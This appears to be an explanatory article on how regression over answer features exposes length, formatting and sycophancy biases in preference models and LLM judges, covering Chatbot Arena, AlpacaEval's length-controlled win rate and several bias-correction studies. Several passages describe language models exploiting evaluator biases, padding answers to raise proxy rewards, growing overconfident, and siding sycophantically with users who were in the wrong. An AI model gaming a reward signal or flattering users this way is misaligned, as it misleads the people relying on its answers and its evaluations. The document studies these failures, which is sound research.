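# How regression on answer features exposed length, style and sycophancy bias in AI evaluators

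## How answers are scored and what a regression on their features measures

Most questions people ask a large language model have no answer key. A request for help with a difficult letter, or for an explanation of inflation that a child could follow, has many good answers. To find out whether a new model handles such requests better than the old one, a developer needs an *evaluator*, a person or AI model that reads the answers and judges them. AI evaluators either learned from records of people's choices or follow a written instruction to act as a judge.

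People comparing two answers may wrongly favour the longer one because it looks thorough, or the one that agrees with them because agreement is pleasant. A model trained on their choices can acquire the same tendencies. To detect these tendencies, researchers measure properties of the answers separately from the score, such as word count or agreement with the user, and use regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how strongly each property is associated with winning. Such studies have repeatedly found evaluators that favour length, certain kinds of formatting, and *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user when the facts or the situation call for correction.

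### Evaluators and their uses

The basic unit of evidence is the pairwise comparison, which records a prompt, two answers to it and which answer the evaluator preferred. A collection of these records is called *preference data*. Comparing answers is easier for people than grading them. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They chose comparisons over absolute scores because a consistent grading rubric is difficult to set for so many different users. Visitors learn the models' names only after voting, which prevents them from judging a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. Hiding the names does not prevent visible features of the answers, such as length, from influencing votes.

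Human voters and paid annotators are slow and expensive, so developers often replace them with a model. A *preference model*, often called a reward model, is a language model adapted to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually collect pairs of answers in which people chose one and rejected the other, then adjust the model until the chosen answers tend to get the higher numbers. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose training became a template for the field, OpenAI trained the preference model on about 33,000 prompts. Annotators ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

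An *LLM judge* needs no such training, because it is a general language model instructed to grade or compare answers. MT-Bench, an early test of chat models, instructs the judge to consider qualities such as accuracy, depth and level of detail, and not to let the length of the answers influence its verdict. These instructions can conflict, since longer answers usually contain more detail, and whether a judge complies has to be tested.

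People use the resulting scores to rank models and to train them. For a ranking, they often compute a *win rate*, which is the share of comparisons a model wins or its average predicted chance of winning. In training, a language model writes answers, a preference model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model towards higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. An evaluator that favours length ranks wordy models too high and, when used in training, makes models wordier.

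### Why the score does not reveal the fault

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between what an evaluation signal rewards and what its users want it to reward. It cannot be detected from the scores alone. Suppose a preference model gives one answer 2.1 and another 1.4. Only the difference between the scores matters, because adding the same constant to both would leave every prediction unchanged. The difference of 0.7 corresponds to a predicted chance of about two in three that people would choose the first answer. But a reader cannot tell from this difference whether the first answer scored higher because it was more accurate or because it was three paragraphs longer.

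Testing a preference model on new comparisons does not reliably expose a bias towards long answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging such a model partly by how often it predicts the winner in pairs it did not see in training. This is a sensible test of whether the model has learned the annotators' choices, but if the annotators favour long answers, a model that also favours them will predict those choices better and score higher.

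The problem gets worse under training. Building on a 2023 result by Gao and colleagues, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) distinguishes a "gold" reward, which represents what people actually prefer and which nobody observes, from the proxy reward that a developer estimates from comparisons. As training raises the proxy score, the language model moves further from its starting point. The gold reward first rises roughly with the square root of that distance, then stalls or falls. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see continued improvement. Gao and colleagues could see the decline because they used a fixed model in place of human annotators, which let them measure the gold reward directly. Aouad and colleagues do the same, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

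Their setting is also favourable because the annotators' choices reflect the gold reward, if sometimes noisily, and the problem is that the proxy copies that reward imperfectly. With length or sycophancy, the choices themselves may depart from what the developer wants. If they do, more comparisons of the same kind would only make the evaluator copy the fault more accurately. The developer needs a measurement from outside the evaluator, which a regression on features provides.

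### The regression

A *feature* is a property of an answer that someone measures separately from the evaluator's score. For each pair, the researcher takes the value of each feature in answer A, subtracts its value in answer B, and fits the formula

P(evaluator prefers A) = sigmoid( b₁ × difference in feature 1 + b₂ × difference in feature 2 + … )

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The numbers b₁, b₂ and so on are the *coefficients*, and fitting means finding the coefficients under which the observed choices are most probable. Because the formula uses differences, exchanging A and B turns a predicted 70% into 30%, and two answers with identical features get 50% each.

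The sum inside the sigmoid is the *log-odds* that the evaluator prefers A. Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so an answer that wins 70 times in 100 has odds of 70/30, or 2.33. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Chance of winning | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 4.00 | 1.39 |
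| 90% | 9.00 | 2.20 |

Statisticians use the log-odds scale because effects can add up on it without producing a probability above 100% or below zero. A coefficient is the change in log-odds that goes with a one-unit difference in its feature while the other features stay fixed. The matching change in percentage points depends on the starting probability. With a coefficient of 0.20, a one-unit difference raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, but from 90% only to about 92%. A coefficient's size also depends on the unit, so the coefficient for a hundred tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) is a hundred times the coefficient for a single token.

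The *Bradley–Terry model*, which statisticians have used since 1952 for sports results and taste tests, is a special case of the formula above. It gives each competitor a strength and sets the log-odds that one beats another equal to the difference between their strengths. When the competitors are AI models, the features are model identities. *Does style matter?*, an analysis by LMSYS, the organisation that ran Chatbot Arena, gives each model its own column, which holds +1 when that model wrote the left-hand answer, −1 when it wrote the right-hand answer, and 0 when it took no part. The coefficient on each column is that model's strength. Only differences between strengths affect the predictions, so the analyst fixes one strength at zero.

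The model can also leave out the competitors' identities and explain strength entirely by measured properties. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a statistical software package, gives an example with fights between Augrabies flat lizards, in which body length predicts the winner with a coefficient of 0.21. The fitted variation between individual lizards is still large, and the guide concludes that length alone explains the results rather poorly. Similarly, a feature of an answer can have a positive coefficient and still account for little of what the evaluator does. A preference model uses the same formula but replaces the weighted sum of features with the output of a neural network. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes its training as logistic regression on differences in reward.

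A regression can also include both identities and features, which researchers call *controlling for* a feature. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* gives an example with seven baseball teams and a term for playing at home. The home term is 0.30, which multiplies the home team's odds of winning by 1.35, so it would win about 57% of games against an equal opponent. Adding this term barely changes the teams' estimated strengths, as expected when every team plays about half its games at home. Milwaukee's strength relative to Baltimore, the weakest team, goes from 1.58 to 1.62. A wordy language model, however, is wordy in nearly every comparison, so controlling for length can change its estimated strength a good deal.

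### Counted features and labelled features

A short program can count some features, such as the tokens in an answer, the items in its lists or the phrases in bold, and anyone who runs it gets the same number. Other features require interpretation, so researchers commonly ask another language model whether an answer is truthful, or whether it agrees with an opinion the user expressed, and record the reply as a label. LMSYS's method allows both kinds, although the features in its own regression are all counts.

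Both kinds of feature are independent of the evaluator in that they are measured without using its verdict. They can still correlate with the verdict, and the regression would find nothing if they were statistically independent of it. A token count is about as independent as a feature can be because it involves no judgement of the answer's quality, but it also doesn't distinguish a useful explanation from padding. A labelled feature is less independent. The labelling model does not see which answer won, but it may make the same mistakes as the evaluator. If an LLM judge and a labelling model both mistake confident, detailed prose for truth, the "truthful" label partly records detail, and the regression will attribute to truthfulness some wins that were due to detail. This kind of measurement error can also distort the coefficients of other features.

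### An example with 100 pairs

In a made-up example, an evaluator compares 100 pairs of answers of unequal length and picks the longer answer 70 times. A researcher then checks the answers for correctness, and the pairs divide as follows.

| Pairs | Longer answer wins | Longer answer loses | Log-odds for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 70 | 30 | 0.85 |
| 60 in which the longer answer is also more correct | 48 | 12 | 1.39 |
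| 40 in which both are equally correct | 22 | 18 | 0.20 |

Suppose A is the longer answer in each pair, and the length feature is 1 for A and 0 for the other answer. The difference in this feature is then 1 in every pair, so a regression on length alone has to predict the same chance that the evaluator picks A in all 100 pairs. The best fit is 70%, which makes the length coefficient ln(70/30) = 0.85. A reader who saw only this figure might conclude that the evaluator strongly prefers long answers.

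Suppose the researcher now adds the difference in correctness to the regression, which is 1 in the 60 pairs where the longer answer is more correct and 0 in the other 40. In those 40 pairs the correctness term is zero, so the length coefficient must equal the log-odds that the longer answer wins, ln(22/18) = 0.20. In the 60 pairs the two coefficients must add up to ln(48/12) = 1.39, so the correctness coefficient is 1.39 − 0.20 = 1.19. With correctness included, most of the apparent preference for length disappears. Being longer now multiplies an answer's odds of winning by about 1.2, and being more correct multiplies them by about 3.3.

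The 0.20 estimate comes from only 40 pairs. Its standard error is √(1/22 + 1/18) = 0.32, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.42 to 0.82. The data are therefore compatible with no preference for length, but also with one nearly as large as the original 0.85. With 10,000 pairs in total, in the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.14 to 0.26, and the researcher could be fairly sure of a small preference for length among equally correct answers.

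The calculation also assumes that length has the same effect whether or not the answers differ in correctness. This assumption can't be tested with these data, because two coefficients always fit two groups exactly. A test would need pairs in which the *shorter* answer is more correct, and the data include none. The formula predicts that the longer answer would win about 27% of such pairs (log-odds of 0.20 − 1.19 = −0.99). If it won half, the evaluator would be rewarding length by far more than 0.20.

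### Confounders and mediators

Whether the second regression corrected the first, so that 0.20 is the true effect of length, depends on why length and correctness are associated. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) defines the two possibilities that matter most here. A *confounder* is a common cause of the thing under study and the outcome, and it can create an association between them even where neither affects the other. A *mediator* lies on the causal path, so the thing under study changes the mediator, which then changes the outcome.

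Length can be a confounder or a mediator, depending on the question. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether bulleted lists win comparisons. Longer answers have room for more lists, so if the evaluator also favours length for its own sake, length is a confounder, and a regression on lists alone will attribute wins to lists that were due to length. Now suppose the question is why one language model beats another, and the winning model tends to write longer answers, which the evaluator prefers partly for their length. Length is then a mediator, one of the routes by which the choice of model affects the verdict.

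The regression is the same for mediation and confounding, which *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) describes as "identical statistically" and separable only on conceptual grounds. Schuler and colleagues likewise tell researchers to decide a variable's role beforehand from what they know about the subject. *Confounding and collinearity in regression analysis* points out, in connection with studies of British voters, that a coefficient shrinking when a new variable enters the regression does not show that the new variable was a confounder.

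The 100 pairs are consistent with two explanations. Correct answers may be longer because they contain more content. In that case correctness is a confounder, 0.85 is inflated, and 0.20 is the better estimate of the effect of length alone. Alternatively, writing out the steps may be what makes an answer correct. Correctness is then a mediator, 0.85 is the whole effect of writing at length, and 0.20 is only the part that does not pass through correctness. Further analysis of the same counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment that varied the length of answers without changing their correctness would help.

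Work on AI evaluators uses the terms "mediator" and "confounder" inconsistently. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which adjusts the win rates of a benchmark with an LLM judge, derives its method by treating length as an undesirable mediator but also calls it a confounder. LMSYS calls length a confounder when adjusting the Chatbot Arena ranking, and concedes that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". By the definitions of Schuler and colleagues, mediator is the better word in both cases, because a model's identity precedes the length of its answers and helps determine it. The distinction matters because adjusting for a confounder removes a distortion, while adjusting for a mediator removes part of what the model did to win. The adjusted ranking is fairer if the extra words were padding, but it penalizes a model whose extra words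 gave an explanation the user needed.

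## Length in preference models trained on human choices

Language models tend to write longer answers after training against a preference model. Researchers had reported this since at least 2020 and mostly attributed it to the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced it mainly to the preference models instead. The study used 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Meta's open language model. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the figures are of historical interest.

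### A weak tendency in the data and a strong one in the scores

Singhal and colleagues trained one preference model on each of three datasets, then trained a language model against each preference model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Open-ended questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
| Source of the preferences | Human annotators | Upvotes | Generated automatically |
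| Size of the dataset | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the preference model on new pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |

Only WebGPT records annotators' choices. Preferences in Stack come from the votes that two answers received on a technical forum. RLCD involves no human choice between answers, because a language model wrote the preferred and rejected answers under different instructions, such as a request to be unhelpful.

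The correlations come from sets of eight answers to the same prompt, so they can't be explained by some questions needing longer answers than others.

Annotators favored longer answers only slightly in the WebGPT data. The longer answer had a 55.7% chance of winning, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.23, yet the preference model trained on this data gave scores that rose steeply with length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked individual training pairs over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the difference between the two scores stayed close to zero, which means the model had learned little from them. Where the difference was large, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher, and in most of its confident mistakes the annotators had preferred the shorter one. Length seems to have been the easiest pattern to learn in data that was otherwise hard to learn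 from.

Preference models do not always favour length. When the same team trained one on judgements of harmlessness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3. Refusals are short and often harmless, so a negative correlation would be expected if the model learns whichever surface features correlate with the annotators' choices.

### Gains within length bands

Training against the three preference models raised the average score by 0.82 on WebGPT, 0.89 on Stack and 0.94 on RLCD. To separate the effect of length from other effects, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the scores before and after training within each band. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers. This controls for length much as a regression would, but without assuming that each extra token has the same effect.

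Within length bands, the gain was 0.02 on WebGPT (about 2% of the total gain), 0.48 on Stack (53%) and 0.25 on RLCD (27%). Nearly all the improvement on WebGPT came from writing longer answers. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training were of similar length. The team trained a second set of models with a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model, which kept the WebGPT answers to 120 tokens on average. In these models, the share of the gain within length bands was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. The share depends on the training, but length accounts for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD in both versions.

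Because length is a mediator here, the within-band gain excludes the contribution of the extra words, useful or not. Those words can be a mix of both, as one pair of sample answers shows. Asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added a long paragraph on why the magnet would fail with the other three.

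### Training on length alone

If preference models reward little besides length, a length formula might do their job. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the preference model with the reward

1 − | length / target − 1 |

which is highest when an answer has exactly the target length. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They also tried a method with no further training, which sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. LLM judges that simulate human annotators then compared the results with ordinary answers from the starting model on 500 new prompts per dataset.

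| Win rate against the starting model (average tokens) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the preference model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Trained on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A formula that scores answers only by their length did about as well as a preference model trained on thousands of comparisons. The judges may have favoured length, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than the answers from length-only training, yet it won less often.

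Training on length must therefore have changed something else as well. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for departing from the starting model discourages repetition and other padding, so the model has to reach the target length by being more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, which supports their explanation, although the rate on Stack barely changed. The experiment doesn't settle whether the preference models had learned anything beyond length, but it shows that a respectable win rate is no evidence that they had.

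### Balancing the training data

One way to remove length bias from a preference model is to remove it from the training data. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs of answers until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original → balanced | 61.5% → 52.6% | 70% → 61.9% | 80% → 73.1% |
| Correlation with length, original → balanced | 0.72 → −0.13 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 0.67 → 0.62 |

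On WebGPT the correlation with length disappeared, but the preference model also lost almost everything else it had learned. Its accuracy was 52.6%, lower than that of always choosing the longer answer. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, so an imbalance in wins between longer and shorter answers can't have been its only cause.

On Stack, balancing lowered the preference model's accuracy on new pairs by eight points. Yet a language model trained against the balanced preference model wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before any training, and the judges preferred them to answers from standard training 57% of the time. Accuracy on new pairs was a poor guide to answer quality here, perhaps because those pairs share the tendency that balancing was meant to remove. The result did not hold on RLCD, where answers from the same treatment won only 44% of comparisons with standard training.

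### Subtracting length from the scores

Length bias persisted in preference models after 2023. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) examined ten preference models from the top of RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a preference model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Eight of the ten strongly favoured longer answers. The team corrected the scores afterwards in four steps, without retraining the models.

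1. Collect a large batch of answers that the preference model has already scored, and record the length of each.
2. To estimate the average score at a given length, take the answers closest to that length and fit a straight line to their scores, giving the most weight to the closest. The height of the line at that length is the estimate. Repeating this for every length produces a smooth curve.
3. Refit the curve several times, giving less weight to answers whose scores lie far from it.
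4. Subtract the curve's value at an answer's length from the answer's score, and rank the answers by what remains.

Suppose two answers score 2.1 and 1.4, and answers of their respective lengths average 1.9 and 1.0. Subtracting those averages leaves 0.2 and 0.4, so the second answer now ranks first.

The procedure is a regression of the score on length alone, with a flexible curve in place of a straight line. It needs no new human choices, and it can process 300,000 answers in about 30 seconds on one processor. But it depends on a strong assumption. Huang and colleagues treat each score as the sum of the answer's true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. They then assume that for any two lengths, the expected difference in true quality between answers of those lengths is zero. If that holds, the curve's differences between lengths reflect only the bonus, and subtracting it removes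 nothing of value. (The method also needs enough answers near each length, and a bonus that changes gradually.)

The 100 made-up pairs in the previous section show what happens when the assumption fails. The longer answer was more correct in 60 pairs, and both answers were equally correct in the other 40. Suppose a preference model scored the longer answer 1.39 higher in the 60 pairs and 0.20 higher in the 40. The longer answer's average advantage is then 0.6 × 1.39 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.91. A correction based on length alone would subtract all of it, although only 0.20 was due to length. This would turn the model's slight preference for longer answers into a much stronger preference for shorter ones. In the 40 equally correct pairs, the longer answer would score 0.71 lower, which corresponds to a 33% chance of winning.

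Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail for some prompts. Their example is a set of prompts that all ask for the most concise answer possible, where length and quality are clearly related. The opposite relationship would hold for requests for thorough explanations, and the correction would then penalise answers for detail the user wanted. To handle such cases, the team offers a multiplier for subtracting more or less than the full curve, but choosing its value requires knowing how length and quality are related in the prompts being used.

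### What the correction gained

Across 33 preference models, the correction raised the RewardBench score by an average of 2.93 points. The average gain was 3.11 points when Huang and colleagues applied a penalty of 0.001 per character before fitting the curve. A few models' scores fell, by about one point at most. The average absolute correlation between answer scores and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

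RewardBench is a favourable test of such a correction, however, because always picking the shorter answer gets 60% of its pairs right, and 90% in its hardest subset of chat questions. The assumption that length and quality are unrelated is therefore false on this benchmark, which helps any method that reduces a preference model's bias towards longer answers. The best multiplier was 1.4, which subtracts more than the estimated bias. Some of the three-point gain probably arose because the better answers in RewardBench are usually shorter, and the correction might have lowered the score on a benchmark where they were usually longer.

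A second experiment by Huang and colleagues is more persuasive. They used the corrected scores to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained language models to prefer the best ones. Across four combinations of language model and preference model, using corrected instead of original scores raised length-controlled win rates, which adjust for length and are covered in the next section, by 6.8 to 9.6 points. Like the correction, this measure assumes that length deserves no credit, so it is not fully independent evidence. The models' results on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following do not depend on that assumption. Training lowered the average result on these benchmarks, but by less when the scores had been corrected.

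The same method can correct for other features. Correcting for headers, lists and bold text raised the RewardBench score by 1.86 points. Correcting for length and formatting together raised it by 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two features may be correlated in a way their method does not handle.

### Correlated features and the next round of training

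Detecting that a score depends on length requires only the scores and the answers' lengths. Showing that removing this dependence improves the score requires a separate measure of quality. That measure must cover the answers a language model writes after training against the corrected score, which may differ from the answers used to estimate the correction. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study this gap in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They are concerned that a language model that can no longer gain by writing at length may exploit another unwanted feature that the preference model rewards.

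They prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule this out, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof uses a simple preference model whose score is the sum of length, a second unwanted feature, and true quality. These features are uncorrelated in the test answers, so removing length from the score appears to work and to leave the other two unchanged.

Training, however, starts from a particular language model, and the features may be correlated in that model's answers. If its longer answers tend to be better, rewarding length also raises quality, and removing the reward loses that benefit. In the proof, removing length changes average quality by −(correlation of length with quality)/β, where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. The same formula gives the change in the second unwanted feature, using that feature's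 correlation with length. Four starting models give four outcomes, where δ is a small positive number.

| Correlation of length with the second feature | Correlation of length with quality | Change in the second feature | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | None | +0.5/β |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β |
| 0.5 | δ | −0.5/β | −δ/β |
| 0 | 0.5 | None | −0.5/β |

All four rows have the same preference model, correction and test results. The correction fully succeeds only in the first row, and it makes the answers worse in the last two.

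Lamparth and colleagues call the third row "bias substitution", which they define as a change in another unwanted feature with no gain in quality. The definition counts changes in either direction, and in this row the second feature falls. So the theorem shows that tests on fixed answers can't reveal the result of a correction, but experiments are needed to find out whether another bias will grow to replace the one removed.

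### An experiment with a length penalty

In their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to score well on a strong open preference model. They subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens from the preference model's score and repeated the training four times at each level. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change.

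Other measures got worse. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answers to factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's stated confidence rose from an average of 0.80 to 0.84 and became a less reliable guide to whether its answers were correct. The probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one fell from 0.72 to 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused these changes.

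Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging and that preference models tend to reward confidence. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment varied only the penalty and did not isolate hedging as the cause. The rise in confidence is also small compared with the fall in accuracy, which may have other causes. The penalty was a fixed amount per token, whereas Huang and colleagues estimate how much to subtract, so the experiment provides little evidence about their method.

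The length penalty in the training experiment did not significantly change sycophancy, although a separate study gave reason to expect that it might. For that study, the team collected 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged that the poster was in the wrong in every case. Answers that took the poster's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the prompt (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), so a penalty on length could push a model towards siding with the user.

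### A second test of the subtraction method

Lamparth and colleagues also tested Huang and colleagues' correction on five preference models. They had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest corrected score. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts, the correction reduced the average correlation between score and length across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037.

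Among answers to the *same* prompt, the four most recent of the five preference models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of these the new bias was stronger than the old one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers after the correction, four of them more strongly than before.

This can happen because the curve is fitted to answers from all prompts at once, so it reflects differences between prompts as well as the preference model's length bias, and the two need not be the same size. In practice, though, the important choice is between answers to the same prompt. Length-controlled win rates fell below their original level in two cases and rose above it in two others, and in one case accuracy on the mathematics problems dropped by 3.6 points.

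Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on removing biases from preference training and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without changing another unwanted feature. In five of the papers, answer quality fell in at least one setting, counting the team's own re-tests. Another twelve reported better answers after training or selection but did not check a stated set of other unwanted features. The remaining thirteen did not measure quality at that stage. The team recommends testing each correction on at least two different starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy. They acknowledge that this test would still miss any feature that researchers did not think to measure.

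## AlpacaEval and the length-controlled win rate

The length-controlled win rates in the previous section come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge replaces human voters. Stanford researchers designed it to compare versions of Alpaca, an early open chat model, and released it in 2023. Other developers then began using it as a public leaderboard.

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. The tested model answers each one, and a judge model compares its answer with an existing one from a fixed *baseline* model. The judge reads the two answers in random order and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo has been both baseline and judge since January 2024, according to the project documentation reproduced on the *alpaca_eval* PyPI page.

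### Evidence of length bias

Dubois and colleagues asked several models either to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, or to answer in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% with the concise instruction and 64.3% with the detailed one. Against the same standard answers, Claude 2.1, a weaker model from Anthropic, went from 9.2% to 24.4%. Its detailed answers scored well above the normal answers of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which won 15.8% of the time.

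The project's human annotators also tended to prefer longer answers. When two answers differed by more than 30 characters, they chose the longer one 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the GPT-4 judge in the first version of the benchmark. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the documentation, *alpaca_eval*, includes results for a mock judge that always picks the longer answer. It agreed with the majority of annotators on 62.2% of pairs, nearly as often as a single annotator agreed with the majority of the others (65.7%).

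The designers did not correct for length at first because people and the judge had similar preferences. They reconsidered once the leaderboard was in use and it became clear that developers could exploit the judge's biases in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

### The regression term by term

The correction, which Dubois and colleagues described in April 2024, estimates what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. It starts from a logistic regression with three terms:

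P(judge prefers the tested model) = sigmoid( θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ )

The model term, θ, is the tested model's strength minus the baseline's, as in a Bradley–Terry model.

In the length term, d is the length of the tested model's answer minus that of the baseline's answer. Dividing d by s, the standard deviation of these differences, puts it on a common scale, and tanh then limits the result to between −1 and 1. The result is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 for an answer two standard deviations longer, and further length adds almost nothing. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expected each additional increase in length to matter less than the one before. The coefficient φ is the strength of the length effect for the tested model.

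The instruction term allows for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. Each instruction has a difficulty γ, and ψ describes how strongly the tested model's results depend on it. The term makes the other estimates more precise by accounting for some of the variation in the verdicts. It is not included to remove a bias, because the choice of model does not affect an instruction's difficulty.

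All three terms change sign when the two models swap places, so the corrected rate keeps the symmetry of an ordinary win rate. Another obvious correction, dividing a score by answer length, would generally lose this symmetry.

### Fitting the regression

With 128 models on the leaderboard, the full formula would have 3 × 128 + 805 = 1,189 unknowns to estimate from 103,040 verdicts. Dubois and colleagues fit it in two stages.

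1. Fit one regression to all the models together, with ψ fixed at 1, and keep only the difficulty γ of each instruction.
2. Fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, using its 805 verdicts and the difficulties from the first stage.

Fitting the models separately means that a new entry does not change anyone else's score. It also means that φ is estimated by comparing instructions on which a model wrote unusually long answers, relative to the baseline, with instructions on which it did not. φ is positive if the judge favoured the model more when its answers were unusually long. But a model may also write more about subjects it knows well, and γ only captures difficulty that the models share. In that case, φ will partly reflect the model's knowledge.

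The fit also includes a weak penalty on large values of φ to deter one kind of cheating. Suppose a developer cuts a model's answers to a few characters, except the few that are excellent and about as long as the baseline's. The model would then win only with the longer answers. An unpenalised regression would attribute the losses to length and predict that the model would usually win if all its answers were as long as the baseline's. With the penalty, the regression attributes poor results to the model term first, and to length only where there is clear evidence for it.

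### Setting the length term to zero

To correct for length after fitting the regression, the analyst sets the length term to zero, calculates the predicted probability for each instruction, and averages the 805 results.

Suppose a hypothetical model has a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 0.8, and the instruction's own term is zero. Its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The terms sum to 0.21, which gives the model a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%, so the model appeared slightly better than the baseline only because its answer was longer.

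If its answer had been one standard deviation *shorter*, the sum would have been −1.01 and the chance 27%. The correction would have raised that to the same 40%.

### Results for the concise and detailed answers

The correction greatly reduced the effect of asking GPT-4 Turbo to be brief or detailed. The results for other models were more mixed.

| Model | Win rate, concise → detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise → detailed |
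|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 21.6% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 12.8% | 15.8% → 22.0% |

The length correction shrank the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates from 41 percentage points to 10 and almost eliminated Mixtral's. Claude 2.1's range only fell from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly. Percentage points are misleading here because the corrected rates start higher. On the log-odds scale, the correction removed 78% of the gap between concise and detailed answers for GPT-4 Turbo, 42% for Claude 2.1 and 33% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The remaining gap may be length bias that the regression missed, or the detailed answers may have been better.

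### Changes in the ranking

Models that wrote short answers rose in the ranking under length control. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Mistral Large gained ten. A version of the small open model Mistral, trained by the company Snorkel, wrote answers averaging 2,616 characters. It fell from 34.9%, which had put it above every standard model except the baseline, to 30.0%, and lost eight places. The largest losses were among open models that had been through preference training, which fits the suspicion that they had learned to exploit the judge's bias toward long answers.

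To test whether the new ranking was better, Dubois and colleagues compared it with Chatbot Arena's, which comes from human votes. Across 38 models, length control raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on resampled data, gave p = 0.07, so the improvement fell just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

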